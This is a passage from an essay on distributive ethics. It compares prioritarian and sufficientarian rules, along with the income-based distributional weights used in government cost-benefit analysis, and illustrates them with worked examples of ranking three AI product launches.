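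In *Relative Priority*, Buchak accepts Pigou-Dalton but gives up separability. She agrees with Parfit that inequality is not bad in itself, but she thinks the well-being of the worse off matters more because they are worse off than others, not because their level is low. Her rule ranks people from worst-off to best-off and gives each position a fixed weight. With her illustrative weights of 5, 3 and 1, Premium scores 5 × 10 + 3 × 43 + 1 × 92 = 271, Broad scores 288 and Basic scores 286. She defends rules of this kind with a version of Harsanyi's observer, who has an equal chance of being anyone. She argues that this observer should be cautious and so give more weight to the possibility of ending up near the bottom.

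The drawback is that people unaffected by any launch can change which launch is best. Suppose there is a fourth group of the same size that never uses the product, and the weights are 7, 5, 3 and 1. Broad beats Basic by 323 to 321 if this group is at level 5, but Basic wins by 420 to 416 if it is at level 20. Parfit ridiculed a similar feature of another theory, on which research into the well-being of the ancient Egyptians could bear on whether to have a child today. But Temkin thinks such facts do matter. He imagines space travellers who can divert a mineral-rich asteroid to a planet, and says they should sacrifice more to do so if its inhabitants are worse off than everyone else in the universe. Whoever is right, Buchak's rule is harder for a developer to apply, because it requires knowing how customers rank against people the product never reaches.

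### Counting the same thing twice

Prioritarians argue that giving extra weight to the worse off does not double-count the diminishing marginal utility of money, which already favours the poor. Diminishing marginal utility is an empirical claim that extra money adds less to a person's well-being the more money they have. Prioritarians add an ethical claim, that a given gain in well-being matters more the worse off the recipient is.

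Suppose again that well-being is the logarithm of income. An extra dollar then adds fifty times as much well-being for someone on $1,000 a year as for someone on $50,000. Their well-being levels are about 6.9 and 10.8, so a priority parameter of 1 gives each unit of well-being for the poorer person about 1.6 times the weight. With both effects combined, the dollar counts about 78 times as much when it goes to the poorer person. Most of that difference comes from the diminishing effect of income on well-being, which a utilitarian would also count.

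Adler and Treich (2015), in *Prioritarianism and Climate Change*, describe a case in which both curves matter. Because investment earns a return, maximising the sum of well-being across generations can require people alive today to live on very little. Diminishing marginal utility reduces this sacrifice, since later, richer generations gain less from each extra dollar. Giving priority to the worse off reduces it further, and the more concave the function *g*, the closer the best policy comes to equal well-being across generations.

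Evaluators can still double-count by mistake. If a developer asked people how much a gain to a poor person *ought* to count, treated the answers as amounts of well-being, and then took square roots, it would apply the same moral judgement twice.

Bentham's Bulldog gives a psychological version of the double-counting worry. He thinks we learn from ordinary goods that each extra unit is worth less, and wrongly apply that pattern to well-being. He says it would be suspicious if moral value happened to diminish in the same way as the value of bananas. He also argues that prioritarians who reject egalitarianism must explain why so many people find it intuitive, and that the explanation will probably discredit their own intuitions too. Parfit's lecture offers a partial answer. He thought that many people who speak of equality, including Nagel, are really moved by concern for the badly off. On that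 account, their intuition is sound but they have misdescribed it. Few people find levelling down appealing, which gives his view some support.

### The scale and its zero

Before prioritarians can give one of two equal gains in well-being more weight, they need a way to tell that the gains are equal. McCarthy, in *The Priority View*, argues that "a unit of welfare" is ambiguous. One kind of scale is based on direct judgements about the size of differences, such as the judgement that going from $0 to $1 is a bigger step than going from $10 to $11. Another is based on gambles, as Harsanyi's was. McCarthy cites experiments in which the two kinds of scale differed, and notes that the same ranking of outcomes could be utilitarian on one and prioritarian on the other. He adds that Parfit tacitly used the first kind in 1991 and the second in 2012. If even Parfit did not notice the difference, McCarthy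 argues, our intuitions about how to distribute units of well-being are probably unreliable.

The reply in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is that an evaluator should settle on a plausible measure of well-being before deciding how to rank outcomes. Whichever measure is chosen, utilitarians and prioritarians who share it will rank some outcomes differently, so prioritarianism is not merely utilitarianism with the numbers changed. This does not show which measure is right, and an evaluator who is unsure of the measure should be correspondingly unsure how much extra weight to give the worse off.

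The Atkinson formula also needs a meaningful zero. Adding the same amount to everyone's level in every outcome never changes a utilitarian ranking, but it can change the ranking under the square-root rule. Broad is the best launch at the original levels. Adding 100 to every level makes Premium best, with 36.30 against 36.25 for Broad. Subtracting 9 instead makes Basic best, with 16.88 against 16.84 for Broad. These shifts change the ratios between people's levels, even though everyone's gains stay the same.

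Nebel considers setting the zero at a natural point, a life that is neither worth living nor worth not living. People whose lives are unrelieved suffering would then be below zero. Prioritarians most want to help these people, but the formula does not work for them. At some parameters it is undefined below zero. At others, it implies that making these people even worse off is an improvement, or that the worst-off among them should give up well-being to those slightly less badly off.

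Setting the zero at the lowest level in any available option avoids negative numbers, but Nebel shows that adding an option nobody would choose can then change how the other options are ranked. Suppose Ann and Bob are equally miserable, and we can raise both by 1 unit or Bob alone by 3. With the zero at their present level, the square-root rule compares 1 + 1 with 0 + √3 and favors helping both. If we add an option that would make both of them 100 units worse off, the zero moves down by 100. The levels become 101 and 101 or 100 and 103, and the rule favors helping only Bob.

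Nebel concludes that we should reject the Atkinson family. A prioritarian can accept this and use another concave function, one that is also defined for negative levels of well-being. Adler prefers the Atkinson family because its rankings stay the same when the unit of well-being changes. Nebel thinks other functions can meet this requirement too, if they apply to quantities with a unit, such as 2 utils, rather than to numbers alone. So his objection applies to a popular formula, not to the principle of priority. Anyone who uses the formula should at least say which level of well-being counts as zero and test whether changing it alters the result.

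### How much extra weight?

The Priority View has no rule for how much more a benefit to the worse off should count. Parfit admitted that "we must simply use our judgement". Critics find this arbitrary, since a prioritarian can support any of several launches by choosing the parameter that sets the extra weight. But the parameter also lets us check whether someone's judgements are consistent. The table gives, for several cases, the lowest parameter at which the Atkinson formula favours the worse off. One case is Parfit's comparison of a world where everyone is at 140 with one where half are at 100 and half at 200.

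| Judgement | Parameter must exceed about |
|---|---|
| Launch Broad, not Premium | 0.25 |
| Give Dolores one unit, not Felicity three | 0.44 |
| Launch Basic, not Broad | 0.73 |
| Prefer everyone at 140 to half at 100 and half at 200 | 1.2 |
| Move Nagel's family to the city, not the suburb | 1.9 |

These figures assume that every case measures well-being from the same kind of zero, and Parfit warned that his own numbers were only rough. Even so, the figures show how much extra weight some familiar judgements give the worse off. With square roots or logarithms, Nagel's family should move to the suburb. Anyone who accepts the formula and is sure that the family should move to the city ought to launch Basic.

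Adler and Norheim count this flexibility as an advantage, because prioritarians can choose any degree of priority between none and absolute. Choosing none is also an ethical judgement, although utilitarians seldom have to defend it as a choice of parameter. Researchers have tried to narrow the range by surveying the public. Sometimes a rough figure is enough, since a developer who sets the parameter above 0.25 can rule out Premium without choosing an exact value.

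### A person's other years

Prioritarians usually apply the weights to well-being over a whole life. Bentham's Bulldog argues that this makes the value of a gain depend on unrelated things. How good it is for him to spend ten minutes enjoying a cake should not depend on how happy he was in forgotten dreams he had as a one-year-old, or on whether he will be happy at 83. Counting only the times a person remembers would not help, because people would then have reason to erase their happy memories so that later pleasures counted for more.

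Parfit's distinction between the size of a benefit and its moral importance offers an answer. The cake is equally good for its eater in every version of the story, but others can have a stronger or weaker reason to give it to him when someone else could have it. This answer works best when people compete for a benefit, and less well when a risky choice affects only one person. It also fits most people's view that Dolores should get the gelato. If she and Felicity feel equally cheerful this afternoon, only the rest of their lives can explain why Dolores should get it, so a critic who thinks those other years are irrelevant has to give it to Felicity.

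Priority could go to people whose lives as a whole are worst, to people who are badly off at the moment, or to the most urgent needs. Parfit considered a choice between treating a painful illness that occasionally afflicts the rich and paying for seaside holidays for the same number of poor people. In his example, the treatment brings so little relief that everyone involved would rather have the holiday. The poor would therefore gain more, and they are worse off over their lives, but the rich are in pain now. Parfit did not think it absurd to treat the illness first, though he set that view aside for the rest of his lecture. A developer could face the same choice between a tool that slightly eases pain for patients in expensive private hospitals and a free service that people on low incomes would enjoy. Priority to those with the worst lives favours the free service, while priority to the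 most urgent needs favours the hospital tool.

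## The case for securing enough for everyone

Prioritarians give a gain less weight the better off its recipient is, but the weight falls smoothly and never reaches zero. Someone at a well-being level of 80 still has a claim to be raised to 92. Sufficientarians give special importance to the level at which a person has enough.

### Frankfurt's two claims

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt put this idea forward in "Equality as a Moral Ideal" (1987), where he rejected the belief that economic equality is valuable in itself. He argued that what matters morally is that each person has enough. If everyone did, it would be "of no moral consequence whether some had more than others". Frankfurt says, in a passage quoted by Shields in *The Prospects for Sufficientarianism* (2012), that people have enough money if they are content with having no more, or if it would be reasonable for them to be. They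 may still be unhappy, but they can't reasonably blame a lack of money.

In 2007 the philosopher Paula Casal separated two claims in this position. The positive claim is that it is especially important for people to live above a certain line, free from deprivation. The negative claim is that above the line, equality and priority for the worse off do not matter. Many egalitarians accept the positive claim and reject the negative one.

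*Justice, Thresholds, and the Three Claims of Sufficientarianism* (Timmer 2021) quotes Casal's counterexample to the negative claim. Every patient in a hospital has enough medicine, food and comfort. A donor then pays for visitors' rooms, delicious meals and good films, and the administrators arbitrarily give all of these to a few patients. That seems unfair, although nobody has less than enough. *How Sufficient is Sufficiency?* (Farrelly 2007) reports Casal's conclusion that principles of sufficiency can supplement equality and priority but not replace them.

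In *Equality, Priority, and Compassion*, Crisp (2003) defends a version of both claims. He imagines an impartial spectator who feels compassion for people who are badly off, but not for people who are merely less fortunate than the very fortunate. The line is where this compassion stops. Gains to people below it take absolute priority over gains to anyone above it, and they count for more the worse off the person is. Someone above the line has no special claim just because others are better off.

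In Crisp's best-known example, set in Beverly Hills, some fine wine can go to 10 Rich people or to 10,000 Super-rich people, and each recipient would gain two units. Crisp says one form of prioritarianism gives the wine to the Rich, which he finds absurd. But only an extreme prioritarian would do this, because a unit for a Rich person would have to count more than a thousand times as much as a unit for a Super-rich person. On the Atkinson formula, with the Rich at 80 and the Super-rich at 90, this requires a priority parameter of nearly 60.

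Knight proposes a cleaner test in *Enough Is Too Much*. Only two people exist, one at 999 units and the other at 1,000, and Knight thinks we have slightly more reason to help the first. With a priority parameter of 1, her gains would get about 0.1% more weight, and probably no one can tell so small a difference from none by intuition. Knight then supposes that she is one unit behind because someone who is now dead racially discriminated against her. In that case, giving her the next unit seems clearly right, even though both people are far above any plausible threshold for having enough. This is a better objection to the negative claim, though it may show only that past injustice matters above the threshold.

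### A change in weight at the line

Shields (2017), in *Reply to Critics*, keeps the positive claim but replaces the negative one with a weaker "shift thesis". On this thesis, our reasons to benefit people may weaken as they become better off, and the rate at which those reasons change shifts suddenly at the line. On a graph of the weight of a gain against how well off the recipient is, a prioritarian's curve would be smooth, while Shields's would have a kink or a jump.

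The line may fall where a reason for helping someone stops applying. Shields believes we have a reason to give people the social conditions in which they can form their beliefs freely. Once someone has those conditions, that reason no longer applies, although others may remain. The line may also fall where one reason begins to outweigh another. Suppose one reason to give someone an extra unit always has a weight of 5, while a second starts above 5 but weakens as the person becomes better off. The person reaches the line when the second reason's weight falls below 5 and the first becomes the stronger of the two.

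Someone who accepts the shift thesis can favour the worse off below the line and simply add up gains above it. They can also care about equality above it, and so object to what the hospital's administrators did. Shields does not say which principle should apply above the line, and grants that sufficiency can be only part of a theory of justice.

Timmer's definition is also broad. Sufficientarians, in this sense, hold that gains in a lower range of some scale take priority over gains in a higher range of the same scale, and that this matters in itself. This excludes prioritarians, who don't divide the scale into ranges, and Rawls's priority for basic liberties over economic resources, which belong on separate scales. Someone who gives the line between the ranges only a minor role alongside other principles still counts as a sufficientarian, so we can infer little from the label about which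 launch they would choose.

### Counting people or adding up shortfalls

To rank the three launches, a sufficientarian needs both a line and a way of counting how far people fall short of it. The simplest method is to count the people below the line. Another is to add up their shortfalls:

*S* = the sum of (*L* − *w*ᵢ) over everyone below the line,

where *L* is the line and *w*ᵢ is person *i*'s level of well-being. People above the line add nothing to the sum, and the best launch is the one with the smallest total. The table again takes one person from each group.

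| Line | What we count | Premium | Broad | Basic | Best launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | People below the line | 1 | 1 | 2 | Premium and Broad tie |
| 42 | Total shortfall | 32 | 28 | 27 | Basic |
| 50 | People below the line | 2 | 2 | 2 | All three tie |
| 50 | Total shortfall | 47 | 41 | 43 | Broad |
| 100 | Total shortfall | 155 | 158 | 162 | Premium |

With the line at 42, Basic comes last if we count the people below it and first if we add up their shortfalls. Raising the line to 50 puts Broad first on total shortfall, because gains to the middle group between 42 and 45 now count. The change happens at 43, where Broad and Basic tie. If the line is so high that nobody reaches it, minimising total shortfall is the same as maximising total well-being, so a sufficientarian who sets the line at 100 and adds up shortfalls agrees with the utilitarian about Premium.

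If the line is set at 42, counting the people below it gives an odd result. Basic is no better than launching nothing, since two people are below the line either way. It raises the worst-off person from 10 to 17, but the count stays the same because 17 is still below the line. Premium moves the middle person from 40 to 43, which counts as bringing one person up to the line. A developer that judged itself by how many people it brought up to the line would therefore do best to look for customers just below it. Timmer quotes a similar complaint from the philosopher Shlomi Segall, in whose example the rule favours Smith, who can cross the line, over Jones, who is worse off and can only get close to it.

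Counting people makes sense when falling slightly short is as bad as falling far short. Frankfurt imagined ten people who each need five units of something to survive, with only forty units available. If everyone gets four, they all die, so it is better to save eight. But the launches differ because a rise from 10 to 17 makes a person's life better even if they stay below the line.

*Sufficientarian Grading Rules and Rankings* (Basili, Savaglio and Vannucci, 2026) treats these methods as separate rankings and describes another, which compares the largest individual shortfalls first. On that ranking, Basic is best whether the line is 42 or 50. Someone who agrees with Crisp that people further below the line should get more weight could instead square each shortfall before adding them up. With the line at 50, the totals are 1,649 for Premium, 1,321 for Broad and 1,189 for Basic, so Basic is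 again best. Economists face the same choice of method when they measure poverty.

### Tiny gains below the line

According to Knight, most sufficientarians give absolute priority to bringing people up to the line, or as close to it as possible. They consider anything else only when options are equally good in this respect. Knight's excessiveness objection is that this demands too much.

Suppose the line is at 100. One person could be at 200 and another at 99, or both could be at 100. Under absolute priority, the second outcome is better, even though one person loses 100 units so that the other can gain one. It would still be better if billions of people had to fall from 200 to 100 for that one-unit gain. In the launch example, with the line at 42, Basic is better than Broad because its total shortfall is one unit smaller. Broad produces five more units above the line, but even five million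 more would not change the ranking.

Caring about equality above the line doesn't solve the problem. Knight compares an outcome in which three people are at 200, 200 and 99 with one in which they are at 300, 100 and 100. The second is much less equal and leaves one person 100 units worse off, but giving absolute priority to reaching the line still favors it, because it brings the third person up to 100. Absolute priority also overrides responsibility. Some people may have to accept half of what they deserve so that others, who burned down their own houses, can rise from 99 to 200.

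Crisp rejected absolute priority for the single worst-off person because it would favor giving that person a chocolate over relieving a thousand others of serious pain. To avoid similar results at his own line, he gives absolute priority only to nontrivial benefits. Knight replies that the difference between a trivial benefit and a nontrivial one may be very small, so a minute increase could turn a benefit that hardly counts into one that outweighs any gain above the line.

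The philosopher Lasse Nielsen distrusts the numbers used in such cases. He argues that if people who have enough cannot become better off in any way that matters to justice, nobody could be at 200 when enough is 100. Shields answers that if massive inequalities among people who have enough were possible, Nielsen's view would still imply that they do not matter. Nielsen's argument is more plausible for a good like freedom from hunger, which a person can have completely, than for well-being as a whole.

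Giving absolute priority to people below the line could also use up a whole budget. Widerquist (2010), in *How the Sufficiency Minimum Becomes a Social Maximum*, points out that rare diseases and hard-to-prevent accidents will always push some people below the line. A society that gives them absolute priority must spend all its discretionary money on ever harder cases, leaving nothing for anyone to consume above the line. A developer that followed this rule might never finish spending on the users who are hardest to reach.

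Knight suggests that sufficientarians give gains below the line extra weight without making them override everything else. The weight has to be moderate, since if a unit below the line counts 101 times as much as a unit above it, putting both people at 100 is still better than having one at 200 and the other at 99. In the launch example, with the line at 42, the gains over no launch are:

| | Units gained below the line | Units gained above the line |
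|---|---|---|
| Premium | 2 | 13 |
| Broad | 6 | 6 |
| Basic | 7 | 1 |

Premium is best if a unit below the line counts less than 1.75 times as much as a unit above it. Broad is best between 1.75 and 5 times, and Basic above 5. Weighting therefore avoids the extreme results, but a sufficientarian has to justify a weight as well as a line.

### Can any line be justified?

Casal found it strange that people could drop from absolute priority to none as soon as they reached the line. The philosopher Richard Arneson similarly objected that a small change in the facts should not produce a large change in what we ought to do. Many critics add that any exact line is arbitrary.

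Timmer replies that other theories contain similar jumps. Under Rawls's theory, people whose basic liberties are secure may suddenly lose their priority to others whose liberties are not. But this reply works only against critics who accept such jumps elsewhere, and utilitarians and prioritarians generally don't have to. Shields can avoid the problem more directly, because his shift thesis lets the weight of a gain start changing at a different rate without dropping sharply.

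Timmer also argues that a distinction can be meaningful even if it has a grey area, just as day differs from night though no particular moment separates them. This is a good reply to anyone who denies that some people clearly have enough and others clearly don't. It is less helpful to a developer choosing between Broad and Basic by total shortfall, because moving the line from 42 to 44 changes which one it would choose, and both numbers may fall in the grey area.

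Frankfurt's appeal to contentment does not settle how much is enough. New Rambler Review's *Why Equality Matters* objects that people who have very little may lower their hopes, while advertising or great wealth may leave others dissatisfied with plenty. If "enough" meant whatever people are actually content with, poor people who had lowered their hopes could already have enough, while rich people who still wanted more could have too little. Frankfurt's alternative test, whether it is *reasonable* for someone to be content, avoids this problem but requires a separate account of what is reasonable.

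Timmer prefers to treat the line as political. On this view, no natural fact fixes the exact level, but a theory of justice may still need a line, and people can choose one through a fair democratic procedure and challenge it later. Basili and colleagues show that some voting rules, including simple majority with an odd number of voters, can select a standard without giving anyone a reason to misreport their preferences. This assumes that each voter has a favourite standard and likes others less the further they are from it. A fair vote would make the standard legitimate for the people who took part, but it is unclear who should vote when a company sells its model in a hundred countries.

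### Capabilities and more than one line

The capability approach, which Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum developed, offers more concrete candidates for the line. A capability is something a person is really able to do or be, such as staying healthy or taking part in politics. The same resources can give people very different capabilities. For example, a person can do far less with a free chatbot if she cannot read or if the model handles her language badly.

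Nussbaum lists ten central capabilities, including life, bodily health, play and control over one's environment, and says that a decent political order must secure a threshold level of each. For life, this means being able to live to the end of a human life of normal length. She allows the thresholds to vary with local beliefs and circumstances. Timmer reports that Nussbaum regards a shortfall in any one capability as a basic injustice, and that having plenty of the others does not make up for it.

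Thresholds based on capabilities are easier to check than those based on contentment. A person who has stopped hoping to learn to read may be content, but still cannot read. Capability thresholds can also take account of changes in society without making equality a goal in itself. For example, if employers accept applications only online, people need better technology to have the same ability to find work. A developer or government might use capabilities to define a minimum standard of AI access.

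The difficulty is that people can fall short in different ways. In Timmer's example, Rich has enough of two capabilities, Poor lacks one of them, and Superpoor lacks the other. Nussbaum's view gives Poor and Superpoor priority over Rich in the capability that each lacks, but does not determine which of them to help first. Knight adds that if each threshold for having enough has absolute priority, every additional threshold creates another way for a tiny gain to outweigh a huge one.

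Basili and colleagues allow some substitution between capabilities. They describe several combinations of capability levels, none of which is at least as good as another in every respect. A person has enough if they match or exceed at least one combination. Good health with basic schooling might be enough, and so might fair health with more schooling. Basili and colleagues prove that a yes-or-no rule for "enough" takes this form exactly when it meets three conditions: greater capabilities never turn a yes into a no, one person's answer does not depend on anyone else's capabilities, and the same standard applies to everyone.

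Sufficientarians can also set more than one threshold. *Sufficiency, Limits, and Multi-Threshold Views* (Hickey 2023) describes a proposal by the philosopher Robert Huseby for two thresholds, a lower one that it is especially important to reach and a higher one above which questions of justice no longer arise. The lower threshold can then identify urgent need without implying that everyone just above it has no further claim. Hickey recommends also limiting how much one person may have, at least while others lack enough. In his example, the gap between incomes of $60,000 and $65,000 might not matter, but the gap between $15,000 and $1 million would.

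Nielsen (2025), in *Multiple Threshold Sufficientarianism*, combines shifts, stacked lines and separate areas of life in what he calls the umbel view (an umbel is a flower cluster whose stalks spread from one point). Basic needs have absolute priority. Beyond them, separate areas of life have their own lines, and Nielsen does not rank a shortfall in one area against a shortfall in another. Inequality stops mattering only when nobody is below any line. If education and health were two such areas and everyone's basic needs were secure, the view might give a developer no way to choose between a tutoring tool and a health tool. Knight's objection still applies to basic needs, though absolute priority is easiest to accept there because even a small gain may matter a great deal to someone in desperate need.

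## How development economics weighs gains to the poor

Economists who evaluate a road, a safety rule or an aid programme almost never know people's well-being levels. They usually know incomes and prices, so they apply the rules to money or to well-being estimated from money.

### Adding up money

Unweighted cost-benefit analysis approves a project if its gains, measured in money, exceed its losses. The usual justification is the Kaldor-Hicks test, named after the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks. A project passes if the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off, whether or not they actually do, as Batley (2026) explains in *Distribution Incidence Research*, a study for the UK Department for Transport.

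In an example Batley quotes from Liscow and Sunstein, a US disaster agency has $10 million for a levee. It can save 50 homes worth $210,000 each in a community where households earn $150,000 a year, or 100 homes worth $90,000 each where they earn $50,000. The first levee saves $10.5 million of property and the second saves $9 million. Under unweighted analysis, the first is the better choice, and the second isn't worth building even if it is the only option, because it costs more than it saves. The richer owners could in theory pay the poorer ones $9 million and still be $1.5 million better off. If they don't, the 100 poorer households lose their homes without compensation.

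An AI developer that ranked new features by what customers would pay for them would also ignore diminishing marginal utility.

### Weighting money by income

A distributional weight is a multiplier that corrects for this. The standard formula is

weight = (*y*_ref / *y*ᵢ)^ε,

where *y*_ref is a reference income, usually the national median, and *y*ᵢ is the recipient's income. The exponent ε is the elasticity of the marginal utility of income, which measures how fast the value of an extra dollar falls as income rises. At zero, every dollar counts equally and the analysis is unweighted. At 1, well-being rises with the logarithm of income, and someone on a tenth of the reference income gets a weight of 10. At 1.4 the same person gets a weight of about 25.

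In the levee example, with $50,000 as the reference income and an elasticity of 1, the richer community's benefits get a weight of one third. Its levee is then worth $3.5 million, against $9 million for the other. The poorer community's levee ranks higher at any elasticity above about 0.14, so choosing between the two doesn't require a precise estimate of the elasticity.

These weights are utilitarian, because they convert dollars into well-being and then count every unit of well-being equally. The economists Daniel Acland and David Greenberg, in *Distributional weighting and welfare/equity tradeoffs* (2023), describe them as correcting a bias, since unweighted analysis understates how much the poor gain or lose. A prioritarian would add a second weight. If the person on a tenth of the reference income has an income weight of 10 and a prioritarian counts each unit of her well-being 1.5 times,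 a dollar to her gets a total weight of 15.

Batley calls the first kind utility weights and the second equity weights. Readers can't tell from the final number which kind an analyst has used, because a utilitarian with an elasticity of about 1.18 would also get 15. Adler and Norheim wrote in 2022 that prioritarianism had not yet influenced government practice, and the official formulas below contain only utility weights.

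### Weights in official use, and GiveWell's

The current edition of the UK government's *Green Book* (February 2026), the official guide to appraising public spending and regulation, uses an elasticity of 1.3. Analysts compare the median income of the group that gains or loses with the national median, after adjusting for household size. They may use weights where relevant, but must also show the unweighted results. The guide counts only value to UK residents, so effects on poor people abroad get no weight.

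The Treasury uses a different elasticity when it gives future benefits less weight because future people will probably be richer. *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* sets this elasticity at 1.0 and lists estimates from 1.0 to 1.5. Under the first document, a pound for someone on a tenth of median income would count about 20 times as much as a pound for someone on the median, compared with 10 times under the second. The two elasticities are hard to reconcile, since both describe how the value of money falls as people get richer.

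The US Office of Management and Budget issued a new version of Circular A-4, its guidance on analysing federal regulations, on 9 November 2023. It let agencies weight costs and benefits by income, with an elasticity of 1.4. According to *Comparing the draft and final Circular A-4*, the new version applied to proposed rules from 1 March 2024. The Trump administration rescinded it in February 2025 and brought back the 2003 version.

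GiveWell, a US organisation that recommends charities working mostly in poor countries, assumes that doubling a person's consumption for a year is equally valuable at any starting level. This amounts to an elasticity of 1, so a dollar does a hundred times as much good for someone living on $300 a year as for someone on $30,000.

GiveWell also has to compare extra income with lives saved. In the moral weights it adopted in 2020, one such doubling counted as 1 and preventing the death of a child under five counted as well over 100. GiveWell relied most on a survey of its donors, and less on a survey of poor households in Ghana and Kenya and on its own staff's views. The weights compare different kinds of benefit but don't count a unit of well-being for more when its recipient is badly off, so the method is still utilitarian in form. It is less clear why donors should have the largest say in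 how much income a poor family would give up for a lower risk of death.

| Elasticity | Where it appears | Weight at a tenth of the reference income | Weight at ten times the reference income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Unweighted analysis | 1 | 1 |
| 1.0 | GiveWell; HM Treasury, for discounting | 10 | 0.1 |
| 1.3 | UK Green Book | 20 | 0.05 |
| 1.4 | US Circular A-4, 2023 version | 25 | 0.04 |

### Counting shortfalls from a poverty line

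Development economists also use a sufficiency line based on income. Since June 2025 the World Bank's international poverty line has been $3.00 per person per day, in 2021 dollars adjusted for price differences between countries. This is the median of low-income countries' national poverty lines. The previous line was $2.15 in 2017 prices. The new line and new price data raised the Bank's estimate of how many people were in extreme poverty in 2022 from about 713 million to 838 million, without anyone having become poorer.

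In 1984 the economists James Foster, Joel Greer and Erik Thorbecke published a family of measures that covers the main ways of counting shortfalls from such a line:

*P*_α = (1/*N*) × the sum of [(*z* − *y*ᵢ)/*z*]^α over everyone below the line,

where *z* is the poverty line, *y*ᵢ is a poor person's income and *N* is the whole population, including those who are not poor. If α is 0, the measure is the share of people in poverty. If α is 1, it is the poverty gap, which is based on the total shortfall. If α is 2, it squares each shortfall first.

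Suppose Ada lives on $1 a day, Ben on $2.70, and two others on $5 and $10. A programme can give 30 cents a day to either Ada or Ben.

| Measure | No programme | 30 cents to Ben | 30 cents to Ada | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share in poverty (α = 0) | 50% | 25% | 50% | Ben |
| Poverty gap (α = 1) | 0.192 | 0.167 | 0.167 | Tie |
| Squared poverty gap (α = 2) | 0.114 | 0.111 | 0.083 | Ada |

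As with the three launches, counting the people below the line favours helping those just under it, while squaring the shortfalls favours helping the worst off. If the person on $10 fell to $4, none of the figures in the table would change.

### The Prosperity Gap

The World Bank also reports a measure that counts everyone. Its Prosperity Gap is the average factor by which people's incomes would have to be multiplied to reach a standard of $28 a day, in the same 2021 dollars:

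Prosperity Gap = (1/*N*) × the sum of 28/*y*ᵢ over everyone.

Someone on $2 a day contributes 14 to the sum, someone on $14 contributes 2, and someone on $56 contributes one half. In the example above, the gap is 11.7 with no programme, 11.4 if Ben gets the 30 cents and 10.1 if Ada does. Gains above the $28 standard still reduce the gap, so the standard doesn't work like a sufficiency line. A different standard would multiply every country's score by the same number and leave the ranking unchanged.

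A small gain to someone with income *y* reduces the Prosperity Gap in proportion to 1/*y*². An extra cent therefore counts a hundred times as much for someone with a tenth of another person's income. This corresponds to an elasticity of 2 in the formula for distributional weights.

If well-being rises with the logarithm of income, the index is prioritarian. Going from $2 to $4 then adds as much well-being as going from $14 to $28, and GiveWell would count the two gains equally. But the index counts the first gain seven times as much, because it reduces a person's contribution to the gap by 7, while the second reduces it by 1. A utilitarian could accept the same index by holding that the elasticity is 2, which would mean that the poorer person's well-being rises seven times as much. The index leaves out anything that income does not capture, such as health.

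### An appraisal that weighting reversed

In *Distributional weighting in benefit–cost analysis is practical and effective*, Acland (2025) applied weights to several proposed US regulations. One would have raised pay for teachers in Head Start, a federal programme for young children from low-income families. Its benefits were 0.624 times its costs without weights and 1.015 times with them, so only weighting brought it just above the break-even ratio of 1.

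Many of the teachers, whom Acland had expected to be poor, live with people who earn much more than they do, and the average weight on the teachers' gains was 0.713, below the weight of 1 at median income. Weighting still strengthened the case for the rule because the taxpayers who would pay for it were even richer, with an average weight of 0.509.

The reversal is uncertain because those two weights alone would raise the ratio only to about 0.87. The published figure of 1.015 must therefore depend on something else or contain an error. But the official analysis left out any benefit to the children, whose households had an average weight of more than 4. Even starting from a ratio of 0.87, the rule would have broken even if benefits to children had been worth about $29 million before weighting, against a cost of $1.89 billion.

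Weights can also work against a policy. Acland studied a rule on testing cosmetics that contain talc, and found that its costs fell on poorer consumers than its benefits did. The average weight was 1.957 on consumers' costs and 1.397 on their benefits, so a $10 million benefit to consumers would count for less than a $9 million cost to them. Weighting made little difference for a rule to protect workers from heat, raising the ratio of benefits to costs from 1.18 to 1.29.

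Batley found that a new weighting method could hurt the people it was meant to help. UK transport appraisals normally value every commuter's hour at £11.28, in 2014 prices, whatever the commuter earns. The new method, which the Department for Transport was considering, starts from what each type of traveller would pay to save an hour and then applies weights. Under it, a car commuter's hour was worth £10.85 and a bus commuter's £4.79. If a scheme saved bus commuters 2,000 hours and cost car commuters 1,500, the usual method would show a gain of about £5,600 and the new one a loss of about £6,700.

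The usual method already leaves out poorer travellers' lower ability to pay to save time. The new method brought that difference back, and its weights didn't fully offset it. However, the department assigned weights by type of trip, such as commuting by bus, rather than by each traveller's income. Batley suspected that the income data were unreliable for such narrow groups and preferred weights based directly on income. Still, before adding weights to an "unweighted" method, analysts should check what it already corrects for.

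### Arguments against weights

Critics worry that analysts will choose weights to get the answer they want. *Distributionally Weighted Cost-Benefit Analysis*, from the Dutch economic research bureau CPB, warns that weighting is prone to misuse and could undermine political support for cost-benefit analysis. Analysts can manipulate results as much by choosing when to use weights as by choosing their size. Guidance from the UK housing ministry, MHCLG, describes weights as most relevant to policies that favour people on low incomes. A department that used them only for such policies would raise the scores of projects that help the poor but never lower the scores of projects that hurt them. The remedy is to fix the elasticity in advance, apply it to every large project and publish results with and without weights. The Green Book fixes the elasticity and requires both sets of results, but lets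 analysts decide when weights are relevant.

Economists also disagree about the right elasticity. They estimate it from how people insure themselves and save, or from surveys of happiness. Batley cites a review by Acland and Greenberg in which the average was 1.3 across UK estimates and 1.6 across all 1,711 estimates. Hammitt (2026), in *Judging social priority and marginal utility*, argues that every method needs strong assumptions because nobody can objectively compare different people's well-being, so analysts must choose weights by judgement. That seems right, and leaving weights out is also a judgement, because it sets the elasticity at zero, well below these averages. An analyst who is unsure can report the elasticity at which the decision changes, as with the 0.14 for the two levees.

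The formula can also give very poor people such large weights that their gains and losses decide every case. Acland calls this the "tyranny of the poor" and limits weights to between 0.2 and 5, while admitting that these limits are arbitrary. They cover the incomes of about 85% of US households, but would work badly for the world as a whole. Everyone with less than about $14,000 a year would get the maximum weight, so an extra dollar would count the same for someone with $14,000 as for someone at the World Bank's poverty line of about $1,100. Without the limits, at an elasticity of 1.6, the formula would count that dollar almost 60 times as much for the poorer person.

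The objection from efficiency is more serious. *Why OMB's Social Welfare Function Is Not Society's*, an article on the 2023 Circular from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), argues that the Circular's weights turned policy analysis towards redistribution and could cause substantial inefficiency when applied to property losses. Suppose a $1 million flood wall would protect $4 million of property belonging to households on three times the median income. At an elasticity of 1.4, their benefits get a weight of about 0.21 and count as only $860,000. If taxpayers on median incomes pay for the wall, it fails the weighted test, even though the households it protects would have paid up to $4 million for it.

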